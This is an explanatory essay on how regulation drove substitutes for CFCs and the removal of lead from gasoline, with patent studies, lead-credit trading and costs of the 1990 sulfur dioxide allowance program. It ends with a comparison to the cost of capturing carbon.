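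This history is the best evidence that substitutes came first, but a patented compound was not yet ready to sell. When DuPont restarted its program in 1986, as it came to accept international controls, it still had to find an affordable way of making each compound in bulk, test it for toxicity and let customers try it in their own machines. The toxicity tests alone would take about five years, even after rival companies agreed to share them. DuPont told the meeting in The Hague that it would spend over $30 million on substitutes in 1988, about as much as it had spent in all the years before. It expected to need more than $1 billion of new investment in the United States. It had already approved a factory for HFC-134a, costing over $25 million, without knowing whether the compound was safe. ACHR News, a trade paper for the cooling industry, dates DuPont's first HFC refrigerants to 1991.

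Before 1987, the obstacles to replacing CFCs were commercial as well as technical. A refrigerator maker that switched to a substitute would have paid several times more for its refrigerant and gained no advantage over its competitors, while everyone shared the benefit of protecting the ozone layer. Rules that applied to all manufacturers removed that disadvantage. The higher price then made little difference to customers because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

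### Counting patents and papers

Dugoua listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She then searched for every English name of each compound in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles from the 1970s to around 2000. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few of them appeared before 1987, and the numbers then climbed steeply.

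Such a rise could simply reflect a boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, an American legal category of chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses them in similar ways, but they have no connection with the ozone layer. Her first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison chemicals from the change in the substitutes:

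effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (comparison chemicals after 1987 − comparison chemicals before)

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the treaty. To make this more plausible, she chose the 28 pollutants whose counts had moved most like the substitutes' before 1987, and she adjusted for differences in what the documents were about. Each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Scientific articles, which she followed until 1995, rose by more than 500 percent.

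Many patents mention several of the 14 compounds, so this method counts some inventions more than once. Her second method, synthetic control, treats the 14 as a single chemical and counts each document once. It compares that chemical with a weighted average of pollutants, chosen to match its record up to 1985 as closely as possible. The estimated increase was about 84 patents and 49 articles a year, or roughly 135 and 180 percent. Dugoua then repeated the test on each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it. Most of these tests produced a smaller gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The synthetic control estimates are lower than the first method's, but they are probably a better guide to how much new work there was.

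### Other possible causes of the surge

When DuPont came out in favor of controls, European chemical companies suspected it of hiding a breakthrough. Firms with finished inventions would have had good reason to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, before a rival could. Dugoua looked for a jump in applications in the months after the treaty was signed in September 1987 and found a gradual increase instead. Within weeks, DuPont and its competitor Allied filed a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the firms that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43 percent of the patents.

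Consumer pressure on brands cannot explain much of the increase in patents, although pictures of the ozone hole had alarmed the public. Six of the 14 compounds had uses that shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of these six rose sharply too. Public opinion may still have contributed by pushing governments to act. Public money cannot explain much of the increase either. Dugoua knows of no program that subsidized research on CFC substitutes, and businesses took out 96 percent of the patents. Government laboratories did help, however. NIST, the American standards agency, studied the physical properties of candidate refrigerants and gave companies the results in a computer program.

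Earlier regulation had no comparable effect. The United States, Canada and the Scandinavian countries banned CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but patents on the 14 compounds stayed flat. Spray makers could comply by switching to butane or a pump, so they did not need to do research. A rule may prompt invention only where existing products cannot satisfy it. But the spray bans are a weak test of that idea, because the 14 compounds were mainly candidates to replace CFCs in foams, refrigeration and cleaning.

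A more serious difficulty is that other events affected CFCs at about the same time. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were probably to blame. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them. This news affected the prospects of CFC substitutes but not those of benzene, so a comparison with benzene cannot remove its influence. Dugoua's estimates also include the effects of ratification, national laws and the later, stricter agreements. They are good evidence that most of the research followed the decision to control CFCs, but weaker evidence that the 1987 treaty alone caused it.

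### How a modest target led to stricter ones

Induced innovation is economists' term for research prompted by regulation or higher prices. Dugoua uses the idea to respond to the economist Scott Barrett, whose 1994 model implied that many countries will join an environmental treaty only when it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Barrett assumed that the cost of cutting pollution stays fixed over time, but in Dugoua's version of the model it falls as countries make cuts, because firms learn and invent in order to comply.

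Suppose eliminating either half of a pollutant's use would prevent damage worth 6, and the first half costs 1 to eliminate and the second half 10. Governments will agree to eliminate only the first half. If research after the agreement lowers the cost of eliminating the second half to 5, a complete ban becomes worthwhile, even though the damage has not changed.

The ozone agreements tightened in this way. The table gives the deadlines for industrial countries, starting from the 1987 text that UNEP publishes.

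| Agreement | CFCs cut by at least half | CFCs phased out | Substances on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | mid-1998 | no date | five CFCs and three halons |
| London, 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1994 (by three quarters) | 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide and others |

The 50 percent cut prompted a great deal of research even though industry could meet it with products already on sale, partly because demand was growing. American production of the two main CFCs rose by 11 and 14 percent between 1986 and 1987, according to the GAO report, so a fixed ceiling would constrain producers sooner than if demand had been flat. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that customers in growing markets would also not keep buying a chemical that might run short. And because the treaty required governments to review the limits from 1990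 onward, companies had reason to expect stricter ones.

The record of costs only partly fits the theory. In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, Hammitt (2000) compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs in the United States with estimates based on later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for the two main CFCs, as the theory would predict, but slightly too low for CFC-113, which electronics firms used. Forecasts from August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

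The invented example leaves out that the expected damage also changed. UNEP's 1989 review warned that atmospheric chlorine would roughly triple by 2050 even if every country obeyed the Montreal treaty. The governments that met in London therefore had both stronger reasons to act and better means, and patent counts cannot show how much each contributed. In the United States, where EPA already estimated that the benefits far exceeded the costs, cheaper substitutes probably mattered most because they weakened industry's resistance. Companies had lobbied against a complete ban in 1987, but by 1991 DuPont was encouraging EPA to bring the deadline forward.

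### Replacements that did harm of their own

Such a fast change depended on HCFCs, which still destroy some ozone. UNEP expected them to take up to 30 percent of the CFC market by 2000. Environmental groups wanted many of them banned, and in 1990 Congress provided for an eventual end to HCFC-22. DuPont objected that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment and keep customers using CFCs for longer. DuPont had an interest in arguing this, but the Philips engineer in The Hague had made a similar point two years earlier, that manufacturers would hesitate to redesign their equipment for HCFC-22 if they might soon have to redesign it again. In Copenhagen, governments let industrial countries use HCFCs as a temporary substitute, provided they stopped by 2030.

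HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate well over a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs as well. HCFCs and HFCs were still an improvement on CFCs, which generally do more damage to both the ozone layer and the climate.

The hurry to replace CFCs left gaps in the checks on their substitutes. GAO found in 1989 that anyone could sell most of the known substitutes, in any amount and for any use, without an EPA safety review. UNEP's review that year concluded that carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for HCFCs, did not need limits in factories that converted it into other chemicals without emissions. Such factories turned out to leak, which is one reason the ozone layer may recover later than expected.

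## How catalytic converters drove lead out of gasoline

Unleaded gasoline already existed, whereas chemists had to develop new refrigerants to replace CFCs. Amoco, an oil company, had been selling a lead-free premium grade in parts of the United States for about 50 years, according to the 1970 newspaper report *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America*. Refiners could raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock, by processing the gasoline further instead of adding lead. But this cost slightly more, and most motorists had no reason to pay for it until the mid-1970s, when carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins.

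### From a smog law to a new fuel

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Congress was targeting carbon monoxide, which deprives the body of oxygen, and smog, which forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) from exhaust. The law set no tailpipe limit for lead, but a separate section let EPA restrict any fuel additive that endangered public health or seriously impaired an emission-control device. EPA eventually used both grounds to restrict lead.

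Nobody was sure that carmakers could meet the 90 percent target. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the law let EPA suspend the standards for a year, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out what the companies could do. EPA granted a delay in 1973, but its interim limits were still strict enough that carmakers put converters on most 1975 models. General Motors had prepared for this by making all its 1971 models able to run on unleaded fuel. Its president, Ed Cole, also pressed the oil industry to supply that fuel, according to Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999).

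A converter is a steel canister in the exhaust pipe, filled with pellets or a ceramic honeycomb that carries a thin coating of platinum and palladium. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons cling to the metal, react there with oxygen and leave as carbon dioxide and water. For carbon monoxide the reaction is:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

The metal speeds up the reaction without being used up, so a few grams can last as long as the car. But lead builds up on the metal's surface, and once it covers the metal, the exhaust gases can't reach the catalyst, so they pass through unchanged. The deposits can also block the flow of exhaust, as EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* explains. A gallon of gasoline contained 2 to 3 grams of lead in 1973, so a 20-gallon tank held 40 to 60 grams, many times the weight of the precious metal in a converter. As little as two tanks of leaded gasoline could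 poison the catalyst, according to TIME's *The No-Lead Era* (1974), and a new converter cost up to $150.

Drivers of the new cars had to be able to find unleaded fuel on the road, so EPA ordered every station that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer it from July 1974. This covered about half of the country's 220,000 stations. Unleaded cost 2 or 3 cents a gallon more, which gave drivers a reason to use leaded fuel instead. To stop them, EPA made carmakers fit a narrow filler neck that only the slimmer unleaded nozzle could enter. The slim nozzle also fitted the wide necks of older cars, so their owners could use either fuel.

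### How leaded sales shrank without a ban

Carmakers fitted converters quickly. One General Motors division had built 10 million by July 1976, according to The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*. But Americans kept their old cars for years, and EPA still let them buy leaded gasoline, so its sales fell only as those cars were scrapped.

This example starts with 100 cars, all using leaded fuel. Each year, owners scrap a tenth of the remaining old cars and buy new ones with converters. The last column assumes that 16 percent of the new cars also get leaded fuel, despite their narrow filler necks.

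| Years since converters arrived | Old cars | New cars | Cars using leaded fuel if nobody cheats | Cars using leaded fuel if 16 percent cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 41 | 59 | 66 |
| 10 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 45 |
| 15 | 21 | 79 | 21 | 33 |
| 20 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 26 |

The 16 percent is EPA's estimate of the real rate of "misfueling" in the early 1980s (*Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline*, EPA Journal, 1985). By then leaded regular sold for about 7 cents a gallon less than unleaded. Some drivers thought their engines needed lead, and some stations illegally pumped leaded fuel through slim nozzles. Ten years after converters arrived, leaded fuel still made up more than 40 percent of sales, close to the 45 percent in the table. The match is partly luck, since the example ignores trucks and assumes everyone drives the same distance.

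Misfueling also defeated the purpose of the converter. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), EPA's official analysis, reported that poisoning the catalyst in a recent-model vehicle raised its hydrocarbon emissions by 500 percent and its carbon monoxide emissions by 300 percent. Converters could reduce the use of lead but not end it while leaded fuel remained legal and cheaper. The analysis expected leaded fuel never to fall below about 20 percent of sales without new rules.

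### Limits on the lead itself

EPA had been working on a health-based limit on lead since 1971. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that they drafted it as new recruits because nobody else was available and few colleagues expected it to succeed. Opponents argued that converters made the rule unnecessary, since lead would disappear along with the old cars. The drafters wanted faster results and a safeguard in case carmakers invented a clean engine that could run on leaded fuel.

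The federal health department was more worried about lead paint. It opposed the rule and told a senator there was no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. The Arab oil embargo also made any change to gasoline look reckless. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, persuaded a court to order a decision, and EPA issued the rule in December 1973. The lead industry sued, and a three-judge appeals panel struck down the rule in January 1975, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in March 1976. After further postponements, the limits took effect in October 1979, when US lead emissions had already fallen by about half.

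Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, set out the limits that followed.

| From | Limit on lead |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline, leaded and unleaded (0.8 in the first year for refineries that raised unleaded output); up to 2.65 for small refineries |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline, with trading between refineries |
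| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1996 | none allowed in fuel for road vehicles |

The 1982 limit of 1.1 grams applied to leaded gasoline alone, while the earlier limit of 0.5 grams was an average over all the gasoline a refinery made, including unleaded. Under the 1979 rule, a refinery that made half its gasoline without lead could put 1.0 grams in each gallon of the rest, and one that made three quarters without lead could put in 2.0. This encouraged refiners to make unleaded, but it also let them use as much lead as before while leaded sales shrank. A limit on each leaded gallon closed that loophole. With unleaded at three quarters of output, 1.1 grams per leaded gallon averages less than 0.3 grams over all gasoline.

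Fleet turnover reduced lead more than the limits did. Newell and Rogers cite an EPA estimate that the limits accounted for about 36 percent of the fall between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. By 1981, turnover and the limits together had reduced lead to a level that turnover alone would not have reached until about 1987.

### Why a deregulatory review ended in stricter rules

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced that it would review the lead limits as part of its campaign to reduce regulation of business. Makers of lead additives called the limits pointless because leaded fuel was disappearing anyway, and small refiners said they could not comply in time. Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that all sides expected weaker rules, but EPA tightened the limits in October 1982.

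Part of the reason was a split among refiners. About 60 percent of refineries counted as small, and many had opened in the 1970s, when federal oil controls favored them. The rules let the smallest use more than five times as much lead per gallon as the large ones. Several large companies had bought equipment to make high-octane gasoline without lead. If the government dropped the limits, that investment would be wasted and competitors could undercut them with cheap lead. Newell and Rogers report that some of these companies concluded they would do better if EPA kept the limits and ended the exemptions for small refineries. American CFC makers later reasoned the same way about their European competitors.

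At about the same time, a national blood survey found that lead in Americans' blood had fallen in step with lead in gasoline, and in 1982 the Centers for Disease Control released new findings on the dangers of lead. The public firmly opposed weaker rules. Bridbord and Hanson give much of the credit for saving the limits to Joel Schwartz, the EPA analyst who later led the 1985 study. Because all these pressures came within about a year, it is hard to tell whether any one of them would have been enough to save the limits.

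The administration still needed to offer small refiners some relief. EPA's analysts proposed an idea that had earlier found little support, which was to let refineries that could cheaply use less lead than the limit sell the difference to those that could not. Loeb argues that these trades mattered more because they made agreement possible than because they saved money. The White House could call the new rules a market reform, large refiners could sell credits, and small ones could buy them to get more time to reduce their lead use.

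### How refineries traded lead

EPA Journal gives an example in which the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and one refinery makes gasoline with 1.3 grams per gallon while another makes it with 0.9. Suppose each produces a million gallons of leaded gasoline. The first uses 200,000 grams more than its limit allows, and the second uses 200,000 grams less. If the first buys credits for 200,000 grams from the second, both comply, and together they use 2.2 million grams, the same as two refineries at the limit.

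Both refineries also gain from the trade. Suppose that avoiding a gram of lead costs the first refinery 2 cents, because its equipment is old, but costs the second only half a cent. They agree on a price of 1 cent per gram. The first pays $2,000 for credits and saves $4,000 of extra processing. The second earns $2,000 for cuts that cost it $1,000. Without the trade, the same reduction in lead would have cost $3,000 more.

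In 1985 EPA also let refiners bank credits by using less lead than the rules allowed and saving the difference for 1986 and 1987. They banked 10.6 billion grams, more than EPA had forecast. Banking made the drop to 0.1 grams more gradual and probably saved the industry more than $200 million. By mid-1987 more than half of the lead that refiners used was covered by traded rights.

The system was harder to police than EPA had expected. Blending alcohol into leaded gasoline lowered its lead content per gallon, so anyone who did it could earn credits. About 600 such blenders, mainly large service stations, joined some 250 refineries in the market. Their reports were full of errors. Some sellers claimed credits for gasoline they never made, and buyers might resell them several times before EPA noticed. In 1987 alone, EPA auditors proposed more than $54 million in penalties. Even so, Newell and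 Rogers judge the program highly cost-effective.

### The costs and benefits of the 1985 rule

In March 1985 EPA announced that it would cut the limit from 1.1 grams to 0.1 within ten months. To estimate the cost, its analysts used a computer model of the American refining industry to calculate the cost of meeting the same demand for fuel under each limit, then took the difference. The table gives their estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars. The first four benefits do not add up exactly to the subtotal because of rounding.

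| Costs and benefits in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less pollution from poisoned converters | 222 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Benefits without blood pressure | 1,924 |
| Less heart disease and high blood pressure in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| All benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
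| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |
| Net benefit with blood pressure | 7,213 |

Schwartz and colleagues calculated the first figure by estimating that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the blood lead level at which doctors then recommended further tests. They valued each case at about $3,500 in treatment and remedial teaching. The figure left out any lasting loss of intelligence and any harm to children with lower blood lead levels. The largest figure relied on two new studies linking lead to blood pressure. EPA did not use it to set the limit because other scientists had not had time to review them.

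Leaded gasoline corrodes exhaust pipes and fouls spark plugs and oil, so the expected savings on maintenance alone exceeded the added cost of refining. This justified the rule even without counting the health benefits. Drivers had not switched on their own because they saw the lower price of leaded fuel at every fill-up, while the repairs came later. They also did not take into account the harm to other people's children.

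Later research has lowered some estimates of how much lead exposure reduces people's earnings. Resources for the Future describes a revision that cut the estimated gain from lower exposure between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s from $110–320 billion to $70–150 billion for each year's newborns. These figures cover lead from all sources, including paint, but even the lower range is large compared with the cost of removing lead.

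EPA estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost another $149 million and bring $193 million to $635 million in benefits. It held back because lead cushioned older engines' valve seats, the metal rings that the exhaust valves close against. The evidence suggested that the risk of damage was small. The US Army had switched 7,600 vehicles to unleaded fuel for three years and found only three cases of worn valve seats. By the time the ban came in 1996, converters and the earlier limits had already removed almost all the lead from gasoline. Leaded fuel made up 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996).

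### How unleaded fuel spread abroad

The Soviet Union began removing lead from gasoline in major cities in the late 1960s, followed by Japan and the United States, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). Japan acted after a 1970 report of high lead levels in people living near a busy Tokyo crossing. Later tests cast doubt on the report, but the government had already told refiners to cut lead, and regular gasoline was lead-free by 1975. Japanese carmakers were also adopting catalytic converters at the time.

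Western Europe took longer. West Germany and then the European Community limited the lead in each liter of gasoline for health reasons, but unleaded fuel remained rare until the 1980s, when alarm about dying forests led West Germany to push for converters. The Community required every member country to offer unleaded fuel from October 1989 and set exhaust limits that in practice required converters on new gasoline cars from 1993. Several governments also taxed leaded fuel more heavily than unleaded. The European Union banned leaded fuel from 2000, with temporary exemptions for a few countries.

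In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, most of them poor or middle-income. That year UNEP and its partners set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles to help them stop. Ipieca, the oil industry's environmental association, says in *The global end of leaded petrol* that it was a founding member. The partnership could not compel anyone. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes how it gave technical advice, helped to upgrade refineries, paid for publicity and worked to overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. In Ghana, the government's resolve strengthened after blood tests revealed high lead levels.

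Officials in many countries believed that cars without converters could not use unleaded fuel, or that older engines would break down without lead. In its 1999 guide, EPA treated both beliefs as myths and put the extra cost of refining at half a cent to 2 cents per liter. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006. Atieno lists Iraq, Yemen, Myanmar, North Korea and Afghanistan among the countries that took much longer, along with Algeria, which was the last to stop, in 2021.

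UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* reports that a study UNEP commissioned put the benefits of ending leaded gasoline worldwide at more than 1.2 million early deaths avoided and $2.45 trillion a year. The dollar figure, about 4 percent of world output at the time of the study, depends on uncertain links between lead, intelligence and crime. The benefits would still far exceed the costs even if that figure were several times too high.

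### How much depended on luck

*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* calls it ironic that the United States removed a poison from gasoline to protect exhaust equipment. Congress wanted to reduce smog, and lead destroys catalytic converters, which were the best device for doing so. Honda met the same emission limits with an engine that needed no converter and could burn leaded fuel. In the 1980s Ford and the British government favored lean-burn engines, which also tolerate lead. If most American carmakers had used either type of engine in 1975, gas stations would have had much less reason to stock unleaded fuel.

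In *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, the economist Freeman counts the removal of lead among the environmental policies whose benefits exceeded their costs, and the control of air pollution from vehicles among those whose benefits did not. This makes the outcome look even more accidental, since by his count a program that wasn't worth its cost led to one of the most worthwhile environmental policies. But the smog program would look better if its benefits included keeping lead out of the air through the use of converters.

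EPA's health rule is the best evidence that lead would have fallen even without catalytic converters. The rule had its own legal basis and supporters, and EPA designed it to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent between 1971 and 1980. West Germany passed its first lead limits without planning for converters, and many African countries gave up leaded fuel when few of their cars had working converters. But a court upheld the American rule by only one vote, and keeping it in 1982 depended partly on refiners who had invested in making unleaded gasoline. Converters had created most of the demand for that gasoline. Without them, the United States would probably still have cut lead, but later and against a more united oil industry.

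Regulators have since used the same mechanism on purpose. Sulfur in fuel also damages exhaust-cleaning equipment, so when EPA tightened emission limits for cars in 1999 and for construction and farm machinery in 2004, it also lowered the sulfur in their fuel. For the machinery, the cut was more than 99 percent. UNEP and its partners have made a similar argument for low-sulfur fuel in poorer countries. Carbon dioxide can't be regulated this way, because converters are designed to produce it and emitting it doesn't impair the car.

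## What it cost to cut sulfur and what it costs to cut carbon

Carmakers wanted unleaded gasoline because lead ruined their catalytic converters. American power companies had no comparable reason to remove sulfur from their smoke, and through the 1980s they argued that doing so would cost too much. The cuts ended up costing between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, at most about 0.03 percent of national income. Congress did not know the final cost when it passed the acid rain law in 1990, so that cost may not explain why the United States cut sulfur dioxide and not carbon dioxide.

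### Three ways to emit less sulfur

A power company can clean a coal plant's smoke, burn different coal in it or run it less. To clean the smoke, it installs a scrubber, a tower in which the exhaust passes through a spray of water and crushed limestone. The sulfur dioxide reacts with the limestone to form a solid:

CaCO₃ + SO₂ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

A scrubber removes about 95 percent of the sulfur, according to *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000). But it is expensive to build and uses some of the plant's electricity.

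Sulfur content varies widely between mines, so a plant can cut emissions by switching to low-sulfur coal, which needs less equipment. Low-sulfur coal releases at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, while the dirtiest American plants averaged more than 4 pounds in 1985. A company that owns several plants can also run the cleaner ones more and the dirtier ones less.

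*Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) puts the average cost of removing a ton of sulfur dioxide in 1995 at $267 with a scrubber and $153 with cleaner coal. Costs ranged from $60 at the plants where switching was easiest to $773 at the most expensive scrubber, so a rule that made every plant cut by the same amount would have wasted money.

### A limit on the total, and a market in shares of it

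Members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills in the 1980s, some of which would have forced power companies to install scrubbers. The 1990 law instead limited total sulfur dioxide emissions and let companies decide how to comply. Its first phase, from 1995, covered 263 generating units at the 110 dirtiest plants. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units at nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the country, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

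Each year the government gave the owners free allowances to emit sulfur dioxide. The number depended mainly on how much fuel a unit had burned in 1985–87. Instruments in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, and owners had thirty days after the end of each year to hand in one allowance for every ton they had emitted (Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues, *Markets for Clean Air*, 2000). They could sell or bank spare allowances, as refiners had done with lead credits. Anyone who fell short paid $2,000 for each excess ton and had to make additional cuts later. Allowances cost a small fraction of that for most of the program's first decade, so almost every company complied.

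The example below uses two invented plants with costs close to the 1995 averages. Each emits 30,000 tons and receives 20,000 allowances. Plant A can cut emissions by switching coal, at $150 per ton removed, while plant B would need a scrubber, at $270 per ton. They agree on a price of $200 per allowance.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if each cuts 10,000 tons | $1.5 million | $2.7 million | $4.2 million |
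| Tons cut if they trade | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Cost of those cuts | $3.0 million | 0 | $3.0 million |
| Payment for 10,000 allowances | receives $2.0 million | pays $2.0 million | 0 |
| Final cost | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |

Both owners save money and total emissions fall just as much, but people downwind of B get no relief. Critics feared that trading would concentrate pollution in a few places, but Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that it created no significant hot spots.

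Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. By 2010 they emitted 5.1 million tons. The 1990 program was only partly responsible for the drop after 2004, which *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) attributes to a stricter rule that EPA issued in 2005. The benefits, mostly to human health, were worth many times the cost.

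### What industry and government expected to pay

In September 1989 Edward Addison, the president of the Southern Company, a large electric utility, testified to Congress for the industry. He said the acid rain proposal could cost customers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion a year after that, and that electricity rates would rise by 5.5 to 13.1 percent in ten states that relied on coal. Weiss and Kong, in *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, written for the Center for American Progress to support a later climate bill, point out that average electricity prices fell by 19 percent after inflation between 1990 and 2006. But many things besides sulfur controls affect electricity prices, so forecasts of the program's own cost are a fairer test.

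| Forecast or estimate | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 1983 studies of a bill requiring scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Electric utilities, 1989 | 5.5, rising to 7.1 |
| EPA, 1990 | 2.3 to 5.9 |
| Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, 1998 | 1.7 |
| Resources for the Future, 1998 | 1.1 |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2000, lowest possible cost in 2010 | 1.0 |

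The price levels differ somewhat, and Chan and colleagues give EPA's 1990 estimate as a single figure of $6.1 billion. An industry official later told HuffPost that EPA had expected costs similar to the utilities' own forecast. That is true of the top of EPA's range, but the bottom was only about twice the later estimates.

In 1997 EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, testified that industry had predicted allowances would cost $1,500 each, and that they were selling for less than $100. According to the trade journal Public Utilities Fortnightly, a White House official said the country was cutting acid rain for less than a tenth of the predicted price. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, said these figures were not comparable. According to them, early forecasts for the full program ranged from $225 to $500 per ton, and companies were actually paying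 about $200 on average, near the low end.

Allowances could sell for half of what it cost to remove a ton because many companies had already paid for their equipment. In 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute expected an allowance to cost about $273 in 1995 dollars, and companies ordered scrubbers and signed long coal contracts expecting similar prices. Once a company has built a scrubber, it will keep using it as long as an allowance sells for more than the running cost, even if it never recovers the cost of construction. Allowances therefore became plentiful, and the price averaged $105 in 1995–96. Montero and Ellerman attribute 27 percent of the gap between the forecast and the actual price to investments that companies could not undo, and 60 percent to cheap coal from the West.

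### The railroads and Wyoming coal

Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana is the cheapest to mine in the United States and the lowest in sulfur, but most coal plants are far away, along or east of the Mississippi. Until the late 1970s a federal commission set the price of rail freight. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts, and by 1993 the average cost of hauling the basin's coal to plants in the Midwest had fallen by more than half. Engineers also found inexpensive ways to burn this coal in boilers designed for eastern coal.

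Many utilities switched to low-sulfur coal simply to save money. Emissions from the units in the first phase fell by almost 20 percent between 1985 and 1993, before the program began. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that railroad deregulation caused about a third of the reduction in the program's early years. Competition from low-sulfur coal also led mines elsewhere to dig coal with less sulfur.

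Carlson and colleagues estimated the marginal abatement cost, the cost of removing one more ton of sulfur dioxide, at more than 700 generating units. In 1985 an average first-phase unit emitted about 27,000 tons, and removing one more would have cost about $360. Cutting emissions to 21,000 tons should have raised that cost to $540, because companies use their cheapest options first. But with 1995 coal prices and technology, the cost at 21,000 tons was only about half the original $360. Cheaper fuel had lowered the cost of removing a ton by about $200, and better technology had lowered it by about $50.

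Trading lowered costs much less. Carlson and colleagues estimated that in 2010 requiring scrubbers would cost $2.6 billion, a uniform limit on emissions per unit of heat $1.8 billion, and perfectly efficient trading $1.0 billion. A uniform limit would therefore have achieved about half of trading's saving over compulsory scrubbers, because it too would have let companies choose their method. In 1995 companies spent slightly more than Carlson and colleagues calculated for a uniform limit, because they were still learning to use the market. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, put the saving from trading in 2002 at $200 million.

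Congress also made the program more expensive than it needed to be. To protect miners of high-sulfur coal, it gave 3.5 million bonus allowances to companies that installed scrubbers. Some state regulators guaranteed that utilities could charge customers for scrubbers but left it unclear whether they could charge for other ways of cutting sulfur.

The sulfur allowance market eventually collapsed. Congress had given EPA no power to tighten the 1990 cap, so as evidence of harm to health grew, the agency tried to do it through a separate rule in 2005. Allowance prices rose above $1,200. In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, partly because it allowed unlimited trading between states, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule set a limit for each state, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. Emissions stayed low because other rules now required the cuts.

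### Why there is no cheap scrubber for carbon

Sulfur is an impurity in coal, while carbon is most of what burns. A ton of coal that is 3 percent sulfur and 65 percent carbon produces about 0.06 tons of sulfur dioxide and 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide, or 40 times as much. To capture the carbon dioxide, a plant typically passes its exhaust through a chemical that absorbs the gas, then heats the chemical to release it. The plant must then compress the gas, pipe it to a storage site and store it permanently underground. These steps use a large share of the energy the plant produces.

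The price per ton of pollutant therefore understates the difference. At $200 per ton in 1995, removing the sulfur dioxide from a ton of this coal cost about $12, or roughly $25 in today's money. Capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide at $100 per ton would cost more than $200, several times what a power company usually pays for the coal. The $100 figure is optimistic for a power plant, since ING's *Carbon capture and storage enters a new era of progress* gives the usual range as $100 to $250.

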